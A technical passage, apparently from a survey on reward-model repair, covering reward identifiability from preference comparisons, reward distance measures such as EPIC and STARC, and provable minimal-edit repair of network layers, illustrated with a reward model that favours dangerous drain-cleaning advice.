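In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues repair a model in many small steps. They compute each state's probability of reaching danger, then shift some probability away from the more dangerous successors of one state at a time. In their worked example, one step cuts the chance of reaching the dangerous state from 1/2 to 4/9. They continue until the chance falls below a chosen limit or no further repair is possible. Unlike reversing a ranking, this method directly constrains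 the probability of reaching danger, but it does not guarantee that the total change is the smallest possible.

### What each measure of size preserves

The table below compares three edits to the drain policy trained with $\beta = 1$: the Euclidean edit with a lead of 0.1, the edit that creates the same lead by lowering only the dangerous score, and the KL repair with an absolute rule.

| Edit | Dangerous | Safe | Refusal | Euclidean change in scores | KL from the unedited policy |
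|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest Euclidean edit | 41.6% | 45.9% | 12.5% | 0.42 | 0.039 |
| Lower the dangerous score only | 39.8% | 44.0% | 16.2% | 0.60 | 0.044 |
| Absolute rule, smallest KL | 0% | 73.1% | 26.9% | infinite | 0.79 |

The Euclidean edit keeps the reward table close to the original, but it changes the relative probability of the two acceptable answers. The safe answer was 2.7 times as likely as the refusal and is now 3.7 times as likely, because the edit raised its score. Both edits that change only the dangerous response keep the ratio at 2.7, which matters if the designer trusts the policy's other choices and wants to remove only the dangerous one. Minimizing the distance between feature weights, as in the car study, does not directly keep the rewards close to the original or preserve such ratios, because a small change in one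 weight can change the rewards of many states at once.

KL divergence has its own weakness because it weights everything by frequency. Removing a response that the policy gives once in a million gives a divergence of about a millionth, which is convenient. But raising the probability of a dangerous response from one in a billion to one in a million gives a divergence of only about 0.000006. A designer who accepts edits because their KL divergence is small could accept such a change without noticing.

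## Theory: what pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

The edits in the previous section started from a known table of rewards. When a network learns its reward from comparisons, many different tables fit those comparisons equally well, and chance partly determines which one training produces. Some differences between these tables have no effect on behaviour, but others determine whether the trained policy is dangerous, and so whether the reward needs an edit.

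### Constants that comparisons cannot fix

The Bradley-Terry model uses only score differences, so adding a number $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ changes no comparison. This is harmless because the KL-regularised policy does not change either. Every term in it is multiplied by the same factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the policy is normalised.

In tasks with many steps, raters compare clips, and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. If both clips last $T$ steps, adding a constant $a$ to the reward at every step adds $Ta$ to both sums, so no comparison changes. But an agent can often choose how long to spend on a task, and then the constant matters a great deal.

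Frye and Feige give an example in a grid world where an agent must get past a box to reach a goal. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. A reward model $\rho$ gives +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for this irreversible side effect and 0 otherwise. A second model, $\sigma = \rho - 1$, subtracts 1 from that reward at every step.

| Path | Steps | Return under $\rho$ | Return under $\sigma$ |
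|---|---|---|---|
| Traps the box in the corner | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Leaves the box movable | 7 | 1 | −6 |

Training on $\rho$ produces the safe path, and training on $\sigma$ produces the unsafe one. Subtracting more than half a point per step from $\rho$ reverses the order of the paths, because the safe path takes two extra steps and its total reward is only 1 point higher. Both models fit comparisons of equal-length clips equally well, yet only $\sigma$ needs an edit.

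Developers can tune the average reward by trial and error, but Frye and Feige point out that each task would need its own tuning and that the trials can be unsafe. Another common remedy is to give every episode the same length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a third, which treats a finished episode as continuing forever in its final state with a reward of 0 per step. Adding two such steps to the unsafe path makes both clips seven steps long. Under $\sigma$ the unsafe path still scores −5 and the safe path −6, so raters who prefer the safe path now contradict $\sigma$. In that paper's experiments, which concern a related quantity, the extra steps reduced the unwanted constant but did not remove it.

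### Potential-based shaping

A much larger family of reward changes leaves the best behaviour alone. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, one state has potential 10, and all others have potential 0. Entering that state adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, every term cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started.

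Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this kind of shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other additive change alters the optimal policies for some reward in some environment. They trace several well-known bugs in hand-made bonuses to this fact. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for each step towards a goal, and no penalty for stepping away, can collect extra reward by walking in circles.

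Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a form of shaping if the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the potential that produces it, $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. The constant was harmful in the box example because reaching the goal ended the episode and so stopped the per-step penalty.

### What each kind of data determines

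*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what remains unknown about a reward even after unlimited data.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with Bradley-Terry errors | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards for transitions the agent can never reach |
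| Comparisons of whole trajectories, without errors | All of the above, the overall scale, and possibly more |
| The full set of optimal policies | Every change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Comparisons of clips of any length leave so little undetermined because they include comparisons of a single step with an empty clip. These fix the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine.

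Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters who sometimes make mistakes provide more information than raters who never do. If 62% of raters choose the dangerous drain answer over the safe one, the model converts that percentage into a reward gap of about 0.5. Raters who never erred would show only which answer is better. A ranking is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because knowing that A beats B and B beats C doesn't settle whether B beats a coin toss between A and C. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy data depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

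### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Euclidean distance counts shaping as a change even though it has no effect on the optimal policy. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC that does not. EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random states and actions from distributions that the developer chooses. Any two rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard form. For a language model that gives one response per prompt, $\gamma$ is effectively 0 and the formula just subtracts the prompt's average score. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho_{\text{corr}}$ between the two standard forms, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho_{\text{corr}})/2}$. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores positive rescaling.

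Of the two drain edits that create a lead of 0.1, the one that splits the change between two scores has a Euclidean size of 0.42, and the one that lowers only the dangerous score has a size of 0.60. With equal weight on the three responses, their EPIC distances from the original are 0.20 and 0.21, so splitting the change has much less of an advantage by this measure.

Minimising EPIC instead of Euclidean distance has a serious drawback, though, since EPIC ignores the scale of the scores. Any edit that reverses the drain ranking has an EPIC distance of more than 0.166. An edit just above that figure can achieve any lead, because multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the lead by 1,000 and leaves the EPIC distance unchanged. The margin would be meaningful only if it were defined as a fraction of the overall spread of scores. Scale does affect a policy trained with a KL penalty, where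 multiplying the scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10. In the original drain example, this raises the share of dangerous answers from 54.7% to 99.3%, at an EPIC distance of zero.

EPIC also depends on rewards that training may never have constrained. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that computing the standard form requires evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) makes a similar criticism about transitions that cannot occur.

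*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that take the environment's transition probabilities into account. A STARC distance removes shaping and differences that leave the expected reward of each action unchanged, rescales both rewards to a common size, and measures how far apart they are. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. A small STARC distance also limits how much return, relative to the range available, one can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct, and a large distance guarantees that some such loss is possible. EPIC provides neither guarantee in this form. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

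STARC distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate for the reward's exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates were still in the expected order, but errors of this size would hide the effect of a small repair.

In the table-editing problem of the previous section, shaping moves every policy's score by the same amount, so it cannot affect whether the near-optimal policies are admissible. If an edit contained some shaping, the designer could remove that part and still meet the requirement with a smaller edit. The smallest Euclidean edit therefore contains no shaping, and it is the same whichever shaped version of the reward the designer starts from. This argument assumes that the designer can change every table entry independently,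 which is not possible when editing a network's shared weights.

### Stating the correction as comparisons

A developer who specifies a correction through comparisons has to choose which alternatives should rank above the dangerous action. The smallest Euclidean edit to the drain scores ranks the safe answer first but leaves the dangerous one at 1.7, far above the refusal at 0.5. If the safe answer is later ruled out, the policy will recommend the toxic mixture rather than refuse. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an agent that ranks three states A, C, B when the user ranks them A, B, C. The agent behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C, the worst state.

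If the refusal must also beat the dangerous answer by 0.1, the dangerous answer falls to 1.2, the refusal rises to 1.3 and the safe answer stays at 1.5. The size of this edit is 1.13. At $\beta = 1$, it raises the share of refusals from 12% to 32%, even though the question has a good safe answer.

The developer must also decide where the correction applies. A comparison on one prompt does not determine what should happen when the prompt is reworded. In control tasks, a comparison of two trajectories constrains only their totals. To make the safe path in the box example beat the unsafe one by 0.1 under $\sigma$, the difference between the totals has to change by 1.1. If the two paths share no transitions, the smallest Euclidean edit has norm 0.32 and makes each of the seven safe steps 0.09 better and each of the five unsafe steps 0.09 worse. Penalising only the push into the corner requires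 an edit of norm 1.1. The smaller edit barely penalises trapping the box, so it may do little to protect a box somewhere else.

A comparison also doesn't determine whether to lower the bad option's score or raise the good one's. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores apart with equal force, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a loss that favours lowering the bad one. Comparisons with a third option can help resolve the ambiguity. In the drain example, raters should choose the safe answer over the refusal 73% of the time if the correction only lowers the dangerous score, and 79% of the time if it splits the change evenly between the dangerous and safe scores. Telling these two rates apart with reasonable confidence takes about 250 independent judgements.

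The margin is harder still to infer. If 100 raters all prefer the safe answer, the best-fitting margin is infinite, but we can conclude only with 95% confidence that it is at least 3.5. The thousandfold reduction discussed earlier requires a margin of 6.9 at $\beta = 1$ with equal reference probabilities, and demonstrating a margin that large would take about 3,000 unanimous judgements. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, even the clearest preference produces only 95% agreement, which the plain formula converts into a margin of 2.9. Choosing the margin based on the level of risk one will accept makes more sense than inferring it from comparisons.

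Disagreement between annotators can also be lost when their comparisons are pooled. The original gap of 0.5 in favour of the dangerous answer could come from annotators who are all slightly unsure, or from a group in which 38% know that the products react and always choose the safe answer, while the other 62% don't know and always choose the dangerous one. The pooled percentages are the same in both cases, and collecting more comparisons from the same group would only make the wrong ranking more certain. If no comparison involves mixing chemicals, the score depends on what the network has generalised from other questions.

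It is also unclear what people judge when they compare clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, imagine one clip of a car speeding towards a wall and another of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward because the car has not hit the wall yet, but they expect most people to prefer the second. They propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available. In their experiments, regret predicted human preferences better than total reward did. If a developer assumes that a preference for the scrape reflects total reward, the correction may teach the model that scraping walls is good. The two interpretations agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, which is a good reason to collect corrections on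 whole trajectories.

### The scores of a trained network are definite

One can reply that most of this concerns the human reward, while the edit changes only the trained network. The network gives each response a definite score, so the developer can compute the safe answer's lead (−0.5 in the drain example) and look for the smallest change in the weights that raises it to $m$. That problem is well defined whatever the human reward is, and the policy will train on the network's scores.

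This is correct and makes the calculation definite, but the developer still has to choose the comparisons and the margin. Two networks that start from different random weights can fit the same data equally well but differ on other inputs, so the smallest edit to each may have quite different side effects.

With a linear reward head, training comparisons constrain $w$ only through the products $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$. Adding an edit $\delta$ to $w$ therefore leaves all the training comparisons unchanged if $\delta$ is perpendicular to every difference vector $h_A - h_B$. If $\delta$ also has a positive dot product with $h_{\text{safe}} - h_{\text{dangerous}}$, a large enough multiple of it corrects the drain answer. When there are far more comparisons than weights in the head, such a $\delta$ usually doesn't exist, and the edit has to change some of the reward gaps that training fitted.

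## Computation: solving for the smallest change in a network's weights

Because the reward head is linear, one can exactly calculate the smallest edit that corrects a ranking and the edit's effect on every other comparison. Weights below the head are harder to edit this way, and the methods for editing them come from research on repairing image classifiers and aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

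### The smallest edit to a reward head

Write $d$ for $h_{\text{safe}} - h_{\text{dangerous}}$, so that the requirement on the edited head becomes $(w+\delta)\cdot d \ge m$. If $w \cdot d$ is already at least $m$, no edit is necessary. Otherwise, split $\delta$ into a part that points along $d$ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part makes $\delta$ longer without changing the gap, so the smallest edit doesn't have one. It must be a multiple of $d$, say $\delta = c\,d$, and the requirement becomes $c\,|d|^2 = m - w\cdot d$. This gives

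$$\delta = \frac{m - w\cdot d}{|d|^2}\; d.$$

For example, suppose a head has two weights, $w = (1.0,\ 0.2)$, with $d = (-1,\ 2)$ and $m = 0.2$. The dangerous answer leads at first, because $w \cdot d = -1 + 0.4 = -0.6$. The gap has to rise by 0.8 to reach $m$, and $|d|^2 = 5$, so $c = 0.16$ and $\delta = (-0.16,\ 0.32)$. The new head is $(0.84,\ 0.52)$, and the safe answer now leads by $-0.84 + 1.04 = 0.2$. The edit has a Euclidean size of 0.36.

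Now take an unrelated comparison, perhaps between two poems, whose internal vectors differ by $g = (0.2,\ -0.6)$. The better poem used to lead by $0.2 - 0.12 = 0.08$. Under the new head its lead is $0.168 - 0.312 = -0.144$, so the edit has reversed this ranking too. In general, the edit changes the gap in any other comparison by

$$\delta\cdot g = (m - w\cdot d)\,\frac{g\cdot d}{|d|^2}.$$

The damage is therefore greatest where $g$ is long and points opposite to $d$. Here the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.99.

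### Many corrections, and comparisons to protect

A developer who knows which comparisons must survive can add them as constraints. Suppose there are corrections $d_i$ with margins $m_i$, and protected comparisons $g_j$ whose gaps must stay at or above $p_j$. The smallest edit solves

$$\min_\delta\ \tfrac12|\delta|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w+\delta)\cdot d_i \ge m_i \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad (w+\delta)\cdot g_j \ge p_j \ \text{ for all } j.$$

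This is a quadratic programme, meaning the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear. It is convex, so a standard solver finds the true minimum if a solution exists. The solution is a sum of the vectors $d_i$ and $g_j$ with nonnegative coefficients, and only constraints that hold with equality can have positive coefficients.

Protecting a comparison can require a much larger edit. If the better poem's lead must not fall below zero, the smallest edit to the two-weight head is $(-1.6,\ -0.4)$, which has size 1.65, more than four times that of the earlier edit. The new head, $(-0.6,\ -0.2)$, meets both requirements, but both weights have changed sign. An unprotected comparison with difference $(1,\ 0)$ goes from a lead of 1.0 to a deficit of 0.6.

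Real heads have thousands of weights, which leaves much more room for a protected edit. If the toy vectors have a third component, with $w = (1.0,\ 0.2,\ 0)$, $d = (-1,\ 2,\ -1)$ and $g = (0.2,\ -0.6,\ 0)$, both original gaps stay the same, but the unprotected edit has size 0.33 and the protected one only 0.51.

Sometimes no edit meets all the constraints. This happens if we can multiply each constraint by a non-negative number and add the results so that the difference vectors sum to zero but the required gaps sum to a positive number. The left side of the combined constraint is then 0 for any head, while the right side is positive, which is a contradiction. Farkas' lemma states that such constraints can conflict only in this way.

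The simplest conflict is between a correction $d$ with a positive margin and a protected comparison whose difference vector is $-d$. The network then represents the two questions so that whatever makes an answer better in one makes it worse in the other. Three or more comparisons can also conflict even when no two of them do. With differences $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, a head can give positive gaps to any two but not to all three.

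If the difference vectors are linearly independent, the constraints cannot conflict, so a head with 4,096 weights can satisfy up to 4,096 of them exactly. The edit may still need to be very large if some of the vectors are nearly parallel. When the constraints do conflict, the developer can let protected comparisons fall short and add a penalty to the objective for each shortfall, or edit a deeper layer so that the internal vectors change.

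### Weighting the edit by ordinary comparisons

Listing protected comparisons works only for those somebody has collected. A cheaper approach is to measure the edit by its average effect on ordinary comparisons instead of by its Euclidean length. The mean squared change in their gaps is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta\cdot g)^2\big] = \delta^\top C\,\delta, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,g^\top\big].$$

$C$ is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors if one counts each pair both ways round, which makes their average zero. Minimising $\delta^\top C\,\delta$ subject to the same correction gives

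$$\delta = \frac{m - w\cdot d}{d^\top C^{-1} d}\; C^{-1} d.$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shrinks the edit along directions where ordinary answers often differ and stretches it along directions where they rarely do. If ordinary answers differed equally in all directions, $C$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula would reduce to the earlier one.

In the three-component example, suppose the third component responds to hazardous chemicals. It is larger for the dangerous drain answer than for the safe one, but hardly differs between ordinary answers. Suppose also that typical (root-mean-square) differences in the three components are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.05, and that they are uncorrelated. The last row below adds a chemistry question whose correct answer has to name the hazardous chemicals. Its difference is $(0.3,\ 0,\ 0.5)$.

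| | Before | Smallest Euclidean edit | Covariance-weighted edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the three weights | none | (−0.13, 0.27, −0.13) | (−0.05, 0.01, −0.73) |
| Euclidean size | 0 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Typical change in an ordinary gap | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Lead of the safe drain answer | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lead of the better poem | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Lead of the correct chemistry answer | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.08 |

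The weighted edit is more than twice as long as the plain edit, but it changes ordinary gaps only about a quarter as much and leaves the poems in the right order. It does this by putting nearly all the change into the third weight, which also reverses the chemistry ranking that the plain edit would have preserved. An average over ordinary comparisons gives little information about rare ones. Here the rare ones are the questions closest to the original mistake, so a developer should probably protect some of them explicitly.

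ROME, a method for rewriting single facts in a language model, applies the same principle to a weight matrix inside the network, using the covariance of the matrix's usual input vectors. Null-space-constrained editing allows only changes that have no effect on a sample of ordinary inputs. For a reward head, this is the perpendicular edit described earlier. Such an edit usually doesn't exist when there are many comparisons, so in practice one has to treat directions with very small variance as if they had none.

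### What small edits to an output layer did in a real network

In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) tested how much editing an image classifier's output layer disturbs its other behavior. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits and to give 100 special images arbitrary labels. Owners use such images as watermarks to show that a copied network is theirs. The researchers then looked for the smallest change to the 1,500 output weights that would alter the label of a chosen watermark, which is much like correcting one bad ranking.

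They measured the size of an edit by the $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute change in any single weight, and by the $L_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. For one correction to a reward head, the smallest $L_\infty$ edit changes every weight by the same absolute amount wherever $d$ is nonzero, and the smallest $L_1$ edit can put the whole change on the weight for which $d$ is largest in absolute value. In the two-weight example, these edits are $(-0.27,\ 0.27)$ and $(0,\ 0.4)$, and both reverse the poem ranking, as the Euclidean edit did.

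The watermark edits had the same shapes. For one watermark that the researchers plotted, the $L_\infty$ edit changed almost every output weight, while the $L_1$ edit changed a single weight by about 35. The table gives the network's average accuracy on ordinary digits after the edits.

| Watermarks removed | Accuracy after smallest $L_\infty$ edit | Accuracy after smallest $L_1$ edit |
|---|---|---|
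| 0 | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 87% | 94% (56% in the worst case) |
| 5 | 59% | 86% (51% in the worst case) |
| 100 | 5% | not attempted |

Removing one watermark under $L_\infty$ reduced accuracy by ten points, even though the edit was provably the smallest possible. None of these edits was required to preserve the network's output on ordinary digits, so the results show that keeping the weight change small does little by itself to guarantee accuracy. Watermarks may be an unusually hard case, since the network was deliberately trained on those labels. The edits also removed watermarks they did not target. In one $L_1$ experiment, an edit aimed at five watermarks removed 80 with no significant loss of accuracy.

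### Turning a deeper edit into a verification problem

The score is not a linear function of the weights below the output layer. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so changing a weight can switch later units on or off. If two layers change at once, the score also depends on the product of their changes.

Goldberger and colleagues deal with the multiplication by changing only one layer. For a fixed input, the layers before it produce the same values, so the only unknowns are the changes in the chosen layer's weights. They build a new network that takes those changes as its input and computes what the original network would output with them applied. They give this network to a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a given range produces a certain output or finds one that does. Here, an input that produces the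 desired output is a successful edit. They repeat the query in a binary search over the limit on the size of the changes to narrow down the smallest edit.

The guarantee is strong, but the computation is slow. Each correction adds another copy of the network to the query, and verification is NP-complete, so the time can grow exponentially. Editing only the output layer under the $L_\infty$ norm avoids this because the problem becomes a linear programme, in which both the constraints and the quantity to minimise are linear. In a small worked example, the linear programme changes two output weights by 1 each and brings the two outputs to a tie at 0. The tie is allowed because the constraint required only that one output be "at least as large" as the other, so a correction to a ranking needs a positive margin.

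Goldberger and colleagues also tried to repair a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that reads the positions of nearby aircraft and advises the pilot whether and how to turn. The system's networks output actions, so they are policies in the sense used here. One of the 45 networks broke a rule that it should advise a weak turn or no turn under certain conditions. The researchers corrected one known violation with the smallest edit to the last layer, used a verifier to find another, added it to the list of violations to fix, and solved again. The edits changed one or two weights by a few thousandths. After three edits, they ran the verifier for several days, then stopped it without a proof that the rule held.

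Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the approach to edits that change several layers.

### Provable repair by linear programming

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows how to formulate the edit to any single layer as a linear programme. A weight in a ReLU network affects both which units are on and what those units pass forward. The paper separates these effects with a "decoupled" network, which contains two copies of the original. The activation channel keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for each input. The value channel uses those settings to compute the output, and only its weights change. Before any edit, the decoupled network gives the same outputs as the original.

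For an input $x$ and a change $\Delta$ in one value layer, the new output is exactly

$$N'(x;\Delta) = N(x) + J_x\,\Delta,$$

where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's weights. In an ordinary network this would be only an approximation for small changes. The algorithm computes $J_x$ for each listed input, writes the required outputs as linear constraints on $\Delta$, and asks a solver for the smallest $\Delta$ under the $L_1$ or $L_\infty$ norm. (Goldberger and colleagues had treated $L_1$ as outside linear programming, but some auxiliary variables bring it in.)

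One of their examples is a network with one input and one output that gives −0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −1 at $x = 1.5$. The new outputs must lie between −1 and −0.8 and between −0.2 and 0. After decoupling, the outputs are

$$-0.5 - 0.5\,\Delta_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 - 1.5\,\Delta_2 + 1.5\,\Delta_3 + \Delta_4.$$

The smallest $L_1$ edit sets $\Delta_2 = 0.6$ and $\Delta_3 = 1.13$, which gives −0.8 and −0.2.

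The same algebra would apply to a feed-forward reward model with score $r$. If $J_{\text{safe}}$ and $J_{\text{dangerous}}$ are the derivatives of the two answers' scores, the correction is

$$(J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{dangerous}})\,\Delta \;\ge\; m - (r_{\text{safe}} - r_{\text{dangerous}}).$$

This is the inequality for the reward head, with $d$ replaced by a difference of derivatives. The published algorithm constrains each input separately, while a comparison links two inputs, but the extension is small because the constraint is still linear.

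If the solver finds a solution, it is the smallest edit to the chosen layer's value weights in the decoupled network that meets the requirements. If it finds none, no edit to those weights can meet them. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train on the faulty inputs, can't prove that no such edit exists, since a failed run may only mean that the developer chose bad settings. However, the repaired model has two sets of weights, so it is no longer an ordinary network. Proving that an edit is the smallest for one layer also doesn't show whether editing a different layer would do less damage.

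### From points to whole regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm can also correct infinitely many inputs at once. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions within which its output is a linear function of the input. Editing only the value channel doesn't move the boundaries of these regions. If a linear function meets a linear requirement at every corner of a region, it meets it everywhere inside, so the algorithm only has to correct the corners.

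In the one-input example, suppose the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5. This range crosses one boundary between regions, at $x = 1$, so the algorithm checks 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Changing one weight by −0.2 is enough. But the number of regions grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, and for networks of realistic size the computation works only for lines and two-dimensional slices of the input space.

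They tested the method on three networks. SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, had to learn the right labels for 752 photographs that such networks often get wrong. A digit classifier had to label 100 digits correctly in any amount of fog, from none to heavy. An ACAS Xu network with 13,350 weights had to satisfy a safety rule on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input. They compared the method with fine-tuning the whole network.

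| Network | Layer repaired | Time | Loss elsewhere | Loss elsewhere with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | best of ten | 8 min 28 s | 5.3 points | 13.4 to 15.4 points |
| Digit classifier | second | 10 min 56 s | 2.4 points | 3.2 to 31.4 points |
| Digit classifier | third | 18 s | 5.9 points | 3.2 to 31.4 points |
| ACAS Xu | last | 21 s | 0 of 5,466 situations | 650 of 5,466 situations |

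Each repair in the table met its whole specification, but not every layer allowed one. For SqueezeNet, the algorithm succeeded in seven of the ten layers, proved that two had no solution and ran out of time on one. The researchers measured the loss for each repaired layer and the table shows the smallest, so 5.3 points somewhat understates the typical loss. In the ACAS Xu network, only the last layer had a solution.

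The aircraft result is the most impressive, because the repair introduced no errors in the 5,466 situations that the network had handled correctly. It also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the ten slices. Fine-tuning had not finished after more than an hour, and it increased the number of mistakes on points sampled from the slices from 3 to 181.

The digit results favour the method less clearly. With good settings, fine-tuning on 100 lines took 1.6 seconds, lost 3.2 points on clear digits and gained 60.0 points on new foggy ones. The provable repairs gained 42.9 and 46.0 points. With bad settings, fine-tuning lost 31.4 points on clear digits and gained 37.7 on foggy ones. The linear programme has the advantage of needing no such tuning, and its result also covers every amount of fog along each line.

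### Keeping the network's architecture, and scaling up

REASSURE, a later method from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), avoids the duplicated network. It leaves the old weights alone and adds small patch networks that act on the faulty regions. In a test on HCAS, another collision-avoidance network, both REASSURE and Sotoudeh and Thakur's method repaired all 87 faulty regions. REASSURE also handled regions in the 784-dimensional space of digit images, where computing all of a network's regions is infeasible.

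*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) presents APRNN, a tool that repairs a network without changing its structure. It may alter only the weights of one layer and the biases (the constants added to each unit's input) of that layer and all later ones. It adds constraints that keep each ReLU on or off at the listed inputs, so the problem is again a linear programme. In a small example from the paper, the network outputs 0.25 at one input and −0.25 at another, and both outputs must come within 0.1 of zero. Changing one weight from −1 to −0.4 and one bias from −0.5 to −0.2 achieves this.

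Any solution APRNN finds is correct, but the extra constraints rule out some edits that would also have worked, so a failure doesn't prove that no repair exists. Tao and colleagues report that APRNN scales to large image classifiers such as ResNet152, runs faster than REASSURE and the decoupled method, and produces repairs that carry over better to similar inputs.

Most reward models for language are transformers, which do not fit these schemes because their attention layers multiply values together. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur note that earlier architecture-preserving methods cannot repair the encoder layers of a vision transformer, which classifies images. Their method, PRoViT, repairs only the last layer, which is linear. The standard linear programme has a variable for every weight in that layer and ran out of memory beyond 700 images. PRoViT changes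 only the weights for labels in the repair set and requires each image's correct label to score higher than every other label did before the repair. It repaired 2,000 images in about 24 minutes and lost 0.12 points of accuracy on other images.

The method starts with one pass of fine-tuning, then uses the linear programme to correct the remaining errors. It includes fine-tuning because tuning the last layer alone generalised well to similar images, raising accuracy on them by up to 54 points, compared with 36 for tuning the whole network.

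A reward head would be a far smaller problem for the solver because it has a single output, so the programme needs only a few thousand variables. The very low loss of accuracy may not carry over, however, because a reward head has only one set of weights. An image classifier has a separate set for each label, and PRoViT can leave most of them unchanged. Nawas and colleagues also found that last-layer repair did not work well on older kinds of image classifier, so its success depends on how well the earlier layers have separated the inputs.

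### Why the guarantee does not extend to all unsafe text

These guarantees cover only the inputs or regions that the developer listed. For a finite list, the developer can confirm that an edit from any method is correct by running the edited network on every item. The solver also proves that the edit is the smallest, or that no correct edit exists. Even after a repair over regions, 290 of the 5,466 aircraft violations outside the repaired slices remained.

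Text is much harder to cover than aircraft positions. A slice of the ACAS Xu input space describes real situations, and a line from a clear digit to a foggy one describes a real kind of change. But text is discrete, so nearly all the points between two sentences in a network's input space correspond to no sentence. Two wordings of the same dangerous advice may also lie far apart. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, and nobody has an exact description of the dangerous ones.

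One can get a guarantee over a region more cheaply by defining the region in terms of the head's internal vectors. If the difference vector may vary by up to $\epsilon$ in each component, the worst gap under a head $w'$ is

$$w'\cdot d - \epsilon \sum_i |w'_i|.$$

For the repaired two-weight head $(0.84,\ 0.52)$, the worst gap is $0.2 - 1.36\,\epsilon$, so the safe answer stays ahead as long as no component moves by more than about 0.147. If we require the worst gap to exceed a margin, the problem is still convex and a standard solver can handle it. But the guarantee applies to vectors, and only testing can show whether a new wording of the dangerous answer falls inside the region. A second dangerous answer about drains, with a different pair of products, could easily fall outside it.

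Corrections can also break behaviour that already works. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in robot controllers, where fixing failures from some starting positions can cause failures from others. The protected comparisons in the quadratic programme are meant to preserve working behaviour, but they too cover only what is on the list.

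### Use on reward models

The provable repairs described above were all made to image classifiers and aircraft advisory networks, none to a reward model. For a reward head, the missing work is mostly experimental. The quadratic programme is simple, and a developer could run it on stored internal vectors without retraining anything. It is still unclear how many corrections a real head can absorb before its ordinary rankings get worse, and the watermark results are a reason not to assume that the number is large.

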